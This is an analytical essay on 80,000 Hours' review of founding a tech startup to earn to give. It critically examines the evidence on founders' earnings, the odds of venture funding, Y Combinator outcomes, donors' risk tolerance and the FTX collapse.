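# Founding a tech startup to earn to give: the 80,000 Hours career review and its critics

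## What the career review says

A capable programmer who wants to do good with her career can keep a salaried job and donate part of her pay, found a company and donate the proceeds if it succeeds, or work on a problem herself, say by running a health charity or researching AI safety. The first two are forms of *earning to give*, which means taking a job that pays more and does no harm, in order to donate a large share of the extra income. The third is *direct work*.

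Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, in July 2011. The organisation strongly emphasised earning to give in its early years and has favoured direct work since around 2015, according to *80,000 Hours*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good). In an early ranking for recent graduates, *In which career can you make the most difference?*, 80,000 Hours listed tech entrepreneurship alongside high-end finance, law, consulting and medicine as a way to earn to give. It makes a fuller case in *Found a tech startup*, a short career review that Todd first published on 6 August 2014. Todd concludes that more people should try founding a tech startup, although it is one of the most difficult paths and suits relatively few.

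Todd asks how much good a founder does straight away, through the product, the money and her influence on others. He then asks how her years in a startup add to her later impact, both by building *career capital* (the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that help a person do more good later) and by teaching her about her own abilities. All of this depends on *personal fit*, meaning how well a person is likely to do in a path compared with others in it.

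### How a founder gets paid

Any large gains a founder makes come from shares, not salary. In an invented example, two founders each start with half of their company. They join a *seed accelerator*, a programme such as Y Combinator that gives very young companies money and training in exchange for shares. It takes 7%, leaving each founder with 46.5%. Then a *venture capital* firm, which invests in young companies, puts in $5 million for 20% of the company, reducing each founder's share to 37.2%.

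This shrinking is called *dilution*, and it does not necessarily leave the founder worse off. If $5 million buys 20%, the company is valued at $25 million, and a 37.2% stake is worth $9.3 million on paper. The founder can spend very little of that yet, because shares usually turn into money at the *exit*, when another company buys the startup or it lists on a stock market. If one more investor takes 20% before then, each founder holds just under 30%, and a sale at $100 million brings each of them about $30 million before tax. If the company folds before an exit, their shares are worth nothing.

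80,000 Hours estimates in a companion review, *Early-stage startup employee*, that founders own 5–50% of their company and take 3–10 years to exit or fail. Early employees typically get 0.1–1% and receive most of their pay as salary.

Because the outcomes vary so widely, Todd uses *expected value*, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a founder has a 5% chance of making $30 million and a 95% chance of making nothing, her expected earnings are $1.5 million, though she will never receive that amount.

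### Direct impact

Todd argues that startups do good in themselves. People buy a product when it is worth more to them than it costs, so a company with many willing buyers creates value that it does not collect, which economists call *consumer surplus*. Todd notes that this does not hold if the company is exploiting a market failure. Innovation is also a public good, since others can build on a new idea without paying for all of it. Because founding is risky, he expects too few people to go into it for status or wealth, which leaves society short of founders. He cites a study in which society gains $50 for every $1 of profit an innovator makes.

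The study is a 2004 working paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, he estimates that innovators capture about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation. They initially get about 7% of the gain, but their share shrinks each year while society continues to benefit, which brings it down to 2.2% over the innovation's whole life. Each dollar of profit therefore corresponds to about $45 of total value (1 ÷ 0.022), of which about $44 goes to everyone else, so Todd's $50 is a generous rounding. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), a later version with estimates for major industries, Nordhaus again found that innovators keep only a minuscule fraction of the gains.

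The rounding matters less than how the review uses the figure. The 2.2% is an average for the American nonfarm business sector over the entire postwar period. It covers *Schumpeterian profits*, the profits a firm makes by capturing returns from innovation, and a founder's payout can include much else. A startup may grow rich by taking customers from a rival with a nearly identical product, in which case society gains hardly any of the fifty dollars. The average also doesn't show how much one extra founder adds. If a competitor would have launched the same product a year later, society gains only one extra year of the product.

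Nordhaus's estimate is also awkward for anyone who plans to get rich and give the money away. He was asking whether the dot-com boom made sense. The value of "new economy" firms rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, and he calculated that such a rise would be plausible if entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the surplus they created. He estimated that innovators in general keep about a fortieth of that share, which benefits customers but leaves founders with less to donate.

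Todd notes that critics have accused some technology companies of exploiting addictive tendencies to gain users, and others of anti-competitive practices that might stifle innovation. He also worries that faster technological progress "without a corresponding increase in wisdom" may do harm in the long run by increasing systemic risks. He ends up "highly unsure about the average impact", which is a better guide than the fifty-to-one ratio.

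### Earnings

Todd calls tech entrepreneurship one of the highest-earning careers on average for people who suit it, with a very high risk of failure. By his account, founders who got venture capital or a place in Y Combinator made millions of dollars a year on average, though over half ended up with a modest salary of $30,000 to $100,000. Software takes little capital, so a founder can start young and change her idea cheaply. Todd adds that this lower risk should also lower the expected payoff. He counts earnings as one form of immediate impact without stating that founders would donate them.

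He then says more generally that US entrepreneurs earn about 18% more on average than similar people who stay in salaried jobs. His source is Levine and Rubinstein's *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?*, a working paper from July 2013. The sentence he quotes from it in his footnote gives the 18% figure only for the *incorporated* self-employed, people whose business is a separate legal entity with limited liability. That figure is a mean, and the median gain was 6%.

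Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* as *Smart and Illicit* (2017). The accepted manuscript, Levine and Rubinstein (2016), has the details. They used a US survey of 12,686 people who were 15 to 22 years old when it began in 1979. Their earnings analysis covered only white men in full-time work and compared each man's earnings as a business owner with his own earnings as an employee. This comparison is important because men who incorporate were already doing well. Incorporated owners earned 75% more a year on average than salaried workers with similar traits, but 29% more than they themselves had earned before.

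Change in a man's earnings when he moves from a salaried job to self-employment:

| | Hourly, mean | Hourly, median | Annual, mean | Annual, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporated | +18% | +5% | +29% | +11% |
| Unincorporated | +3% | −4% | +9% | −1% |

The unincorporated self-employed include many carpenters, truck drivers and car mechanics. At the median, they earned less per hour once they worked for themselves, and their yearly income stayed roughly level only because they worked longer hours. They also outnumber the incorporated several times over, so the 18% figure doesn't describe "US entrepreneurs" in general.

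The 18% figure cannot stand for startup founders either, since the median incorporated business in the survey had two employees. 80,000 Hours made this correction itself two years after the review. *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs* (2016) tied the 18% to incorporated businesses and warned that their owners are still very different from startup founders. Levine and Rubinstein also found a gain at every tenth of the earnings distribution, including the bottom, which 80,000 Hours thought suspicious. If even the least successful owners came out ahead, the group does not look much like the founders in Todd's review, most of whom ended up on a modest salary.

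The finding is fairly robust within the population it covers. Owners whose businesses fail leave self-employment early, which could inflate the average, but when Levine and Rubinstein gave short spells of self-employment the same weight as long ones, the mean hourly gain fell only from 18% to 15%. They say explicitly that they are not estimating what would happen to a randomly chosen person put in charge of a company. A programmer wondering whether to seek venture capital can learn very little from the 18% figure.

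### Contacts, career capital and exploration

On advocacy, Todd argues that founders have many chances to meet influential and wealthy people in technology, and that these contacts are particularly valuable because the industry could transform society. He rates founding as one of the best options for career capital because founders have to learn technical and business skills fast, they meet a lot of people, and the attempt looks impressive even if the business fails, at least in cultures that tolerate failure, such as the US and the UK.

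This is plausible, but none of the review's three footnotes supports it. One cites Nordhaus, and the other two cite Levine and Rubinstein. Levine and Rubinstein's study does offer a little indirect evidence. Men who returned to salaried work after running an incorporated business earned about the same real wage as before, or somewhat more. If the same were true of startup founders, the financial cost of a failed attempt would be mostly the income and pay rises they missed in the meantime. This evidence would only weakly support the stronger claim that founding is among the best ways to build career capital.

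The case for exploration rests on how widely outcomes vary. Most businesses do not succeed, and the top 1% take most of the gains. Someone who might be in that group therefore has a lot to gain from finding out, and she can stop if the early signs are poor. A person who already has good reason to think she would be an average founder has much less to gain from exploring.

### Who should try it, and how

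Todd says a founder should be intelligent, independent, persistent, willing to take risks, and able to develop strong technical skills and work very long hours for 3–7 years. She also needs to be well rounded, because two or three people do everything early on, and the company needs someone who can sell. He writes that successful tech entrepreneurs often studied quantitative subjects at top universities and got involved in business young. The work offers autonomy and interesting problems but is hard to fit around a personal life. Todd also mentions multiple reports of discrimination against women in technology.

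He also says that successful founders are willing to break the rules, again citing Levine and Rubinstein. Their published results are more striking than his summary. They use "smart and illicit" for people who scored above the median on an aptitude test and reported more illicit activity in their youth than most. When such men became incorporated owners, their median annual earnings rose by almost $7,000, or 12%, compared with $716 for everyone else. Levine and Rubinstein found no gain among men who scored in the top quarter but reported less illicit activity in their youth. That might discourage a gifted, law-abiding programmer, although the results are for owners of ordinary incorporated businesses.

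The advice on next steps is more cautious than the headline. Todd wants readers to test their potential while keeping their options open, by meeting entrepreneurs, reading startup "horror stories" and learning to program. After that, the normal path is to find a co-founder, build a prototype and apply to an accelerator. Entrepreneur First, a scheme for would-be founders, takes people who do not yet have an idea or a co-founder. Those who are not ready can join a startup as an early employee, although in the companion review 80,000 Hours expects this to bring about the same financial returns, on average, as a job at a large company.

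### How firmly 80,000 Hours stands behind it

The review has two labels. 80,000 Hours defines the first, "sometimes recommended", as a recommendation to take this career if it fits you better than the others it recommends. This leaves open how founding ranks for someone who could do several of these careers equally well. The second label, "exploratory career profile", describes the research. The review doesn't define it, but the ordinary meaning is a first look, which matches a ten-minute text with three footnotes, so the verdict is best treated as informed opinion.

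The text also seems not to have changed since mid-2014, the date of the only update of the review that appears in 80,000 Hours' entrepreneurship archive. In June 2026 the page still had the sentence giving the 18% figure for "US entrepreneurs", ten years after the organisation's own correction. 80,000 Hours still listed the review on its site in August 2026.

Todd does not compare founding a startup with AI safety work. He comes closest when he raises the worry that technology could outrun wisdom, but he gives no advice on which products to avoid or on working on the risks directly. The site's categories imply that 80,000 Hours ranks AI safety work higher. In June 2025 it listed founding a tech startup under "sometimes-recommended careers" and AI safety technical research under "top-recommended careers". In the companion review on early employees, which does discuss AI, 80,000 Hours says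 it would not typically recommend a startup job over working at an impactful organisation right away, except at startups that are truly taking off.

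## How likely success is and what founders earn

Todd does not footnote his claim that founders with venture capital or a place in Y Combinator made millions of dollars a year on average. The estimates behind it come from a study by economists Robert Hall and Susan Woodward, and from calculations Ryan Carey did for 80,000 Hours in 2014. Ben West, a startup founder, redid Carey's main calculation in 2022. All three averages cover only founders who already had backing from an investor or accelerator.

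### Founders who get venture capital

In 80,000 Hours' *The payoff and probability of obtaining venture capital*, Carey reports the 2008 status of the 22,004 companies in Hall and Woodward's data, all of which had received venture capital since 1987.

| Outcome | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Listed on a stock market | 9% |
| Sold to another company | 26% |
| Closed, or went over five years without new funding | 34% |
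| Unknown, most of them probably still operating | 31% |

Although 35% reached an exit, Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, estimate that almost three-quarters of founders got nothing for their shares. When Carey asked Hall about the gap, Hall explained that many sales do not cover the investors' *preferences*, the sums that venture capitalists are entitled to take out before the founders get anything. If investors have a prior claim to $20 million and the company sells for $15 million, they take the full $15 million.

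The mean payout was $5.8 million per founder. Only a quarter of founders got anything, so those who did averaged about $23 million, and a few made over a billion. In a small sample of 66 founders whose companies went public, the average stake was worth $40 million. If nine percent of founders take their companies public, stakes of that size would average $3.6 million across all founders, well over half of the mean payout.

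The $5.8 million estimate is less certain than it looks. The 2008 version of the same paper gave $4.4 million. Hall and Woodward's earlier paper, *The incentives to start new companies* (2007), gave about $9 million, but that was the total for all of a company's founders. Hall and Woodward were also less interested in the mean than in how little such a gamble is worth to a cautious person.

The figure also does not support Todd's phrase "millions of dollars a year", which fits only the Y Combinator estimate. The figure is the payout for the whole venture. Spread over 3–10 years, it comes to roughly $0.6–1.9 million a year.

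### The odds of getting that far

Carey knew of no direct count of the companies that want venture capital, so he estimated the number. He had three rough figures for how many new businesses Americans start each year: about 8 million without employees, over 1 million still in preparation, and about 1.4 million people newly self-employed. These overlap, and he settled on 2–10 million. Most are businesses such as shops and restaurants. He guessed that 2–6% want venture capital, based on surveys of how much small firms expected to grow and an older estimate of how many were candidates for it.

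The estimates range from 40,000 startups a year (2% of 2 million) to 600,000 (6% of 10 million). About 1,350 companies a year were getting their first venture capital deal, which is 3.4% of the lowest estimate and 0.2% of the highest. Carey rounds the 3.4% up to 4%.

Some of the inputs are questionable. In the main text, Carey says that 27% of companies in preparation leave that stage each year, which would imply about 2 million new companies. In the appendix, he uses 12.9%, which gives his estimate of 1 million.

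Carey also checked the result against investors' own accounts. A partner at the venture firm August Capital read 500 to 800 business plans a year and made one or two deals, a rate of 0.1–0.4%. Other sources gave 0.25–1%. A startup can approach many firms, so its overall chance of funding is higher than its chance with any one of them, and Carey's best guess was 1%.

One attempt is therefore worth roughly $58,000, which is 1% of $5.8 million. At the ends of Carey's range it would be worth about $12,000 or $200,000. Nick Laing, commenting on West's recalculation, suggested a comparison with a tech job that reliably pays $150,000 a year. $58,000 is less than five months of that salary. If the attempt costs our programmer a year's salary, she needs a 2.6% chance of raising venture capital to break even. If she can tell after six months that it isn't working and goes back to a job, she needs only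 1.3%.

This calculation leaves out several factors, most of which favour the founder. Some companies do well without venture capital, using the owner's savings, loans, revenue or money from wealthy individuals. The 1% figure also averages over everyone who wants funding, including people with no prototype and no technical skill. Carey notes that 59% of accelerator graduates raise further money within a year, though not always from venture capitalists. However, founders get funding only after months or years of work, and then usually spend several more years on a below-market salary.

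### Y Combinator founders in 2014 and 2022

Carey studied Y Combinator because it was the best-known accelerator and had public data. In April 2014 its roughly 634 companies were worth about $26 billion. He estimated that the founders owned about $9 billion of this, or $14 million per founding team. Many of the companies were too young to have grown, so he also looked separately at those that joined in the first five years, from 2005 to 2009. Their founders averaged $48 million per team, or $30 million if 2009, the year Airbnb joined, is excluded.

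He chose a figure about midway between the two, $39 million. Dividing by 2.2 founders gives about $18 million each, and dividing that by 7 years gives $2.5 million a year. The higher and lower figures would have given about $3.1 million and $1.9 million a year, so including or excluding one company changes the result by more than a third.

Three companies, Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe, accounted for 78% of all founders' equity. Of the roughly 145 companies from the first five years, 12% were worth $40 million or more, and another 10% had sold for between $5 million and $40 million. Carey thought the founders of the rest had probably earned little beyond their salaries of about $50,000 a year with early investment and $100,000 with venture capital.

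Carey based his low estimate on the price Y Combinator paid for its shares. That price valued a new company at $1.7 million and the founders' shares at $1.6 million, or about $100,000 per founder per year. This is probably too low, since founders accept a poor price in return for training and contacts. He expected future founders to average between $100,000 and $2.5 million a year. Y Combinator was accepting 2.5% of applicants.

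His inputs were about right. *YC Portfolio Stats* (Altman, July 2014) reported that Y Combinator's 716 companies were worth over $30 billion in total and that it had accepted under 3% of applicants to its then-current batch.

Eight years later, West (2022), in *Entrepreneurship ETG Might Be Better Than 80k Thought*, repeated the exercise. He added up the latest public valuations of Y Combinator's top companies and counted every other company as worth nothing. The total was $561.5 billion, an average of $142 million across 3,951 companies. He used Carey's finding that founders own 35%, which gives about $50 million per team, or roughly $22 million per founder at 2.3 founders per team.

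That is only about a fifth more than Carey's $18 million. The yearly figure rose much more because West's companies averaged 4.6 years old, so he divided by fewer years. Using each company's own age, he got $3.8 million a year. Excluding companies that started after 2019, most of which had not had time to become valuable, he got $8.2 million a year.

West also applied a *discount rate*, the percentage by which money counts for less with each year it is delayed. At 12% a year, $1 million that arrives in seven years is worth about $409,000 today (0.88 multiplied by itself seven times). He chose 12% as the average return on the American stock market, and 20% because he had heard that figure for the returns to building the effective altruism community.

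| Discount rate | All companies | Without post-2019 companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.8 million a year | $8.2 million a year |
| 12% | $2.0 million a year | $4.3 million a year |
| 20% | $1.3 million a year | $2.9 million a year |

The 35% share is a weak point in the estimate because Carey calculated it for the companies of 2014, and later dilution may have lowered it. If the true share in 2022 was 25%, the undiscounted figures fall to about $2.7 million and $5.8 million.

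80,000 Hours replied in January 2023 that West's estimate agreed with what its review already said about average earnings. Updating the review was not among its top priorities.

### Objections to the averages

Many of the comments on West's post were about the valuations. One reader, Michael_2358, called 2014–2021 a massive asset bubble with venture-backed startups at its centre. Another pointed out that a private company that last raised money at the peak would still be valued at that price. Altman had written more generally in 2014 that "Intermediate valuations aren't worth very much". West answered that Carey's figures for the 2005–09 companies partly addressed this, and that a company can outlast a bad market, as Airbnb and Stripe were founded in 2008 and 2009.

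Later figures for the total favour West. According to Y Combinator's *Press & Media* page in April 2026, the accelerator had funded over 5,000 companies with a combined valuation of over $800 billion. Under West's assumptions about shares and team size, that is about $24 million per founder, slightly more than in 2022. An older total of $600 billion, still on the same page, would give $18 million. But much of this value is still on paper and can change quickly. *Pulling back the curtain on the magic of Y Combinator* (Broe, 2025) listed Stripe at $70 billion, and a year later *Y Combinator W26 Batch* (Dominguez, 2026) listed it at $159 billion.

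A stricter estimate counts only companies that have listed or been sold. Broe used public data on 4,939 Y Combinator companies up to December 2024 and estimated that those that had listed or been sold had created more than $300 billion in market value. On West's assumptions, that is roughly $9 million per founder, even with every company still in private hands valued at zero.

Four companies, Airbnb, DoorDash, Coinbase and Instacart, account for over 84% of that $300 billion. Without them, the average drops to about $1.5 million per founder for years of work, and most of the remaining founders will get less than that.

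Another commenter, Tyler Maule, raised a related objection. He wrote that roughly all the value in West's data came from the top 8% of companies, and that a founder who only just gets into Y Combinator should not expect the results of an average one. His objection also applies to people who found a company because of career advice, since they are probably less suited to it than people who were going to do it anyway.

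Maule also complained that the data leave out the 98% of applicants whom Y Combinator rejects. West had acknowledged this, but he objected to assuming that rejected applicants earn nothing. Y Combinator had rejected him, and he had still made about as much as the average in his post. Maule replied that he assumed only that rejected applicants would do much worse on average. West's own case cannot settle this, because founders who fail after a rejection are less likely to write about founders' earnings.

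In Broe's comparison, about 4.5% of Y Combinator companies reach a valuation of $1 billion, against 2.5% of other startups with early venture funding, and 45% raise a *Series A* (usually the first large round of venture capital), against 33%. Founders who are rejected by Y Combinator but find money elsewhere therefore keep a fair share of the potential gains. Most founders who find no money presumably do not, but the comparison group excludes them.

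### Acceptance and outcomes since 2024

Getting into Y Combinator has become harder. Tan (2024) reported in *Meet the YC Winter 2024 Batch* that it accepted 260 companies from over 27,000 applications, just under 1%. By June 2025 the rate was 0.8%, according to *Garry Tan on YC's first Spring batch* (TBPN Digest, 2025), a summary of an interview with Tan, who runs the accelerator. That is a third of the rate in Carey's day. A strong applicant's chances may have fallen by less, because some of the extra applications probably come from weaker applicants. Applications from 18- to 22-year-olds had more than doubled in a year.

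Broe found that about 10% of all Y Combinator companies had reached an exit, 13% had closed and 76% were still going. The closure rate is low partly because many of the companies were only a few years old. In the older batches, buyers had acquired between 25% and 50% of companies after ten years. Together, these acquisitions brought in only about $15 billion, although Broe warns that some prices are missing. A founder whose company survives for ten years as a modest private business has little to donate beyond her salary.

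Most startups entering Y Combinator now work on AI. Tan put the share at 50% or more in winter 2024, and TBPN Digest gives 90% for spring 2025. Some of these companies are earning money unusually early. *YC's Record Breaking W26 Demo Day Recap*, an investor's newsletter, counted 14 of the roughly 200 companies in the winter 2026 batch with annualised revenue of at least $1 million by the day they presented to investors. That was three times as many as in the previous batch, and one company had reached $27 million. The newsletter's subtitle describes investors as "paying double", which would let founders raise the same amount for a smaller share of the company.

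It is too early to know whether AI founders take home more than the founders in Carey's and West's data did. Startups from the winter 2024 batch are under three years old, and few founders reach an exit that soon. Early revenue does not guarantee an exit, and investors have reasons to talk up these companies.

### Can anyone tell who will succeed?

These averages matter less to a person who can tell in advance that she is well above or below them. In 80,000 Hours' *Entrepreneurship* (2012), Carl Shulman argues that founders can predict this at least partly. He compares founding to poker, where nobody can count on winning on a given night but some players reliably do better over time.

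His most striking evidence comes from a Canadian programme that graded over a thousand inventions from A to E on factors such as market demand, competition and difficulty of manufacture. Half of the 24 inventions graded A reached the market, compared with about 16% of those graded B or C and 4% of those graded D. None of the 163 graded E did, although almost half of their inventors carried on after hearing the grade.

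A bad grade also made inventors more likely to give up, which exaggerates the difference in success between grades. B and C inventions reached the market about four times as often as D inventions overall, but only 2.7 times as often among inventors who persisted. The grades were still useful for predicting whether an invention would reach the market, but that is a different outcome from a software founder getting rich.

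Shulman also cites a 2006 study by Paul Gompers and colleagues, which covered companies that received venture capital between 1975 and 2000. Among otherwise similar companies, the chance of a stock-market listing was 30% if the founder had already taken a company public, 20% if the founder had tried and failed, and 18% for a first-time founder. These rates are far above Hall and Woodward's 9%, so only the differences between founders are very useful here. Shulman concedes that previously successful founders may owe some of their advantage to contacts and easier access to money.

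His other evidence is weaker. He cites signs that the world's three richest men were exceptionally intelligent, but we can't tell from this how many equally intelligent founders failed. He also notes that about half the founders backed by two leading accelerators had studied computer science, but this reflects whom accelerators choose rather than which founders succeed.

West took nearly the opposite view in an essay he wrote while running a healthcare startup. He argued that success depends heavily on things founders do not control, above all the industry. One study he cited attributed 19% of the variation in companies' profitability to their industry and 32% to everything else about the company, which leaves about half unexplained. He credited Amazon's success less to Jeff Bezos's thrift than to his decision to enter online retail just as internet use was growing rapidly. He advised starting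 from the *base rate*, meaning how often similar companies have succeeded, before considering one's own merits.

West also cited the Gompers study as evidence that even researchers who believe in skill find only a modest effect. A critic in the comments considered the increase from 18% to 30% large. The critic also argued that spotting a growing industry early is itself a skill, so the Amazon example is weak evidence that luck determines founders' success. West agreed that much of the disagreement was about the size of the effect.

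For someone deciding whether to found a company, the critic has the stronger argument. A rise from 18% to 30% increases the expected payoff by two-thirds, even though 70% of such founders still don't take their company public. But this advantage applies to people who have already taken one company public, so it doesn't help first-time founders. They have to look for other signs that they will succeed, and recent ones are hard to interpret. The VC Corner, a newsletter on startup investing, reports that the investor Rebel Fund finds better results among younger Y Combinator founders and those in the San Francisco Bay Area. Moving there might help, or ambitious founders may be more likely to live there already.

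A direct test may be more informative. Shulman recommends a frank private conversation with an experienced investor. West relays a suggestion to spend 6–12 months building a company good enough for Y Combinator or another top accelerator, and to close it if none accepts. At a salary of $150,000, that would cost $75,000–150,000 in lost pay. An applicant with an average 0.8% chance of getting in, and an average payout of $9–24 million if she does, could expect a return of about $70,000–190,000, before subtracting the cost of further years on low pay if she succeeds. At best, that return would roughly cover the pay she lost during the test. The test is a much better bet for someone with good reason to think her chances are several times higher.

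## From expected income to expected good

A founder who wants the money for herself has reason to be wary of an average payout in the millions, because she will most likely get nothing. Carl Shulman argued in 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* (2012) that someone who plans to give the money away can reasonably accept much more risk.

### Why donors can take more risk

An extra dollar is usually worth less to a person the more money she has. Economists describe how quickly its value falls with the *coefficient of relative risk aversion*. At a coefficient of 0, each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last. At 1, doubling her wealth halves the value of an extra dollar. At 2, doubling her wealth cuts that value to a quarter, and at 3, to an eighth. Economists can use the coefficient to calculate a gamble's *certainty equivalent*, which is the guaranteed sum she would value as much as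 the gamble.

Shulman took his figures from Hall and Woodward's 2007 paper. At a coefficient of 0, the certainty equivalent is simply the mean payout.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Certainty equivalent per founding team | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.2 million | 100% |
| 1 | $2.0 million | 22% |
| 2 | $0.9 million | 10% |
| 3 | $0.6 million | 7% |

The value drops steeply because a few teams made most of the money. Two-thirds of teams got less than $1 million, while the 2% that got more than $100 million received half of the total.

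A tenth pair of shoes does a Google engineer little good, but his tenth donation can help as much as his first by vaccinating another child. Shulman concludes that the engineer can often be *risk-neutral* about donations, treating a gift of $1,000 as equal to a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000. This holds only while his donations are too small relative to the cause to use up its best opportunities.

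Instead of giving $10,000 from his salary, the engineer could found a company and promise charity, say, half of any proceeds above $10 million. His own spending would be about as safe as before, and his expected donation would be far larger. Shulman calls this gain a "free lunch".

Founding looks less attractive as a way to fund charity once the odds of getting venture capital are included. Shulman mentions these odds but leaves them out of his calculations. On Hall and Woodward's figures, a lone venture-backed founder with this plan would give about $3.6 million on average, and nothing in 87% of cases. With Carey's best guess of a 1% chance of funding, the expected gift is $36,000. If the attempt costs the engineer 18 months of pay, charity loses $15,000 of his usual donations, so it still comes out ahead. With one equal co-founder, however, his expected gift falls to roughly $15,000 and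 the gain disappears. The argument is much stronger for a founder with a 10% chance of funding. It also requires founding to pay more on average than a salary, since risk alone doesn't benefit charity.

### When a gift is too large

Shulman's condition hardly matters to most founders. Suppose extra money becomes less valuable to a cause at the same rate as it does to a person with a coefficient of 1. A gift of $30 million to a field that already has $1 billion loses about 1.5% of its value. The same gift to a field with $10 million loses more than half, although the founder could reduce that loss by spreading the money over several causes or many years.

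The condition can settle the question for billionaires. 80,000 Hours published a podcast interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in April 2022. Robert Wiblin, the organisation's head of research, introduced the interview with a choice between donating $1 billion for certain and a 10% chance of donating $15 billion. He wrote that a donor should take the gamble because it is worth $1.5 billion on average, and called this approach "totally rational".

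The journalist Matt Yglesias objected, and that November Wiblin (2022) withdrew the advice in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. He now leaned towards the sure billion, because $15 billion would more than double, and perhaps quintuple, the money available in the neglected fields that Bankman-Fried cared about most. The last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. Wiblin would still choose a 10% chance of $15 million over a sure $1 million, because $15 million would add less than 1% to the money in the fields he would want to fund.

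If the good a cause does grows with the logarithm of its funds (again a coefficient of 1), the better choice depends on how much money the cause already has.

| Money the cause already has | Gain from a sure $1 billion | Gain from a 10% chance of $15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | ln(6/5) = **0.182** | 0.1 × ln(20/5) = 0.139 |
| $20 billion | ln(21/20) = 0.049 | 0.1 × ln(35/20) = **0.056** |

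The two options are equal if the cause already has about $11.5 billion. An extra $15 billion would then multiply its money by 2.3, which is near the bottom of Wiblin's range. His revised answer is therefore right on this model unless his lowest estimate is accurate.

A commenter called Misha thought the gamble was probably still correct and complained that Wiblin had not looked at how quickly returns fall. To prefer the sure billion, one must believe that adding $15 billion would cut the value of a further dollar to about a third. Misha doubted this, because Open Philanthropy, a very large funder of such causes, had not drastically changed its standards for global health grants when its funds changed a lot. For work on the long-term future, he suggested buying a big stake in the chipmaker TSMC. Wiblin answered that a controlling stake would tie up more than $200 billion, about 100 times what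 anyone had spent on targeted AI alignment work, but agreed that there was a plausible case for either choice.

Much of this disagreement is about which money to count. Misha put the effective altruism movement's funds at about $60 billion before FTX collapsed and $20 billion afterwards. If the good done grows with the logarithm of funding, the gamble is the better choice at either level. Wiblin was thinking of a few neglected fields with much less funding.

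Wiblin also pointed out that small donors face a problem because businesses tend to do well and badly together. A founder is most likely to have money to give when other donors are rich too. If a slump cut a field's funds from $20 billion to $5 billion, each further dollar would be worth four times as much on the logarithmic model, but few startups would be paying out. Founders who give to causes that already rely on technology fortunes should therefore be more cautious than Shulman's argument implies.

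### Other ways to take the risk

Brian Tomasik's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup* tried to combine several of these corrections. He started from about $6 million in equity per venture-backed founder and assumed that each additional donated dollar does less good. He also cut company payouts above $50 million by 30%, because most talented people can guess that they won't be as successful as Bill Gates. With his default settings, founding did slightly more good per hour than a salaried job, but other plausible settings reversed the result.

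His most optimistic input is a 30% chance of getting venture capital on each attempt, which he describes as a guess for people who could get a job at Google or Microsoft. At 18 months per attempt, such a founder needs five years on average to get funding, then about four and a half more to reach an exit. At Carey's 1%, getting funding would take an average of 150 years. Tomasik considered Carey's figure too low, but even a 10% chance would mean 15 years of trying, which would almost certainly put the salaried job ahead.

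Another proposal is to compare a startup with an equally risky investment in an index fund, since a risk-neutral donor can take risks without founding a company. Our programmer could keep her job, borrow as much as she has saved, and invest all of it in the stock market. If the market returns 12% a year, the figure West used, and the loan costs 4%, she can expect 20% a year on her savings (twice 12%, minus 4%). Discounting at 20%, the higher of the two rates West used, gives Y Combinator founders an average of $1.3 million a year.

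That is still many times a programmer's salary, for the few who get in. A startup is riskier than this doubled investment, so the fair discount rate may be even higher. But few lenders would let her borrow enough to match a startup's risk, and founders mostly invest years of work rather than money they could put into an index fund.

### Bankman-Fried and FTX

After studying physics at MIT, Bankman-Fried joined the trading firm Jane Street to earn to give. He then started the trading firm Alameda Research and, in 2019, FTX. He told 80,000 Hours that he had given FTX a 20% chance of any success, which made him the most optimistic person at the company, but that he went ahead because success would be worth so much. He thought donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it. In the same conversation, Wiblin suggested that an altruist might sensibly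 stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing.

80,000 Hours also featured him on its page about earning to give. In October 2021 a post on the EA Forum, which its author no longer endorses, argued that his fortune, made in about four years, was a reason for more effective altruists to try for tens of billions of dollars. Supporters added that selfish founders gain little from turning a $10 billion company into a $100 billion one, so altruists might face less competition at that scale. One commenter pointed out that venture capitalists already push founders to aim that high. Another, a founder whose company had failed, agreed that founding had the highest expected value but warned that it was very likely to corrupt a person's values.

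*EA and the current funding situation*, a forum post from before FTX collapsed, was more guarded. It described FTX's growth as unusual but not a fluke, and warned that funding could fall a lot if FTX crashed.

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. It had lent customers' deposits to Alameda to keep the trading firm in business. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later on seven counts of fraud, embezzlement and conspiracy. He is serving 25 years and has applied to President Trump for a pardon, according to The Straits Times' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026).

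In June 2026 an appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion. The judges held that, given the strength of the evidence, his claim that he could have repaid customers did not matter, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports.

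Did the advice to think in expected value contribute to the fraud? *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, a forum post from the weeks after the collapse, argues that effective altruist ideas partly motivated Bankman-Fried's risk-taking. It quotes his talk to Stanford students, in which he said that anyone with more than a 30% chance of reaching her target was almost certainly aiming too low, and that the median founder on such a path should expect to donate roughly nothing.

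This shows that he publicly endorsed the philosophy, but it is weak evidence about why he misused deposits. The post concedes that his personality probably explains much of what he did, and it does not claim that effective altruism encourages dishonesty more than other movements do. West, who spent a couple of months at Alameda before the alleged crimes, remembers a lot of dysfunction there but nobody defending theft for a good cause.

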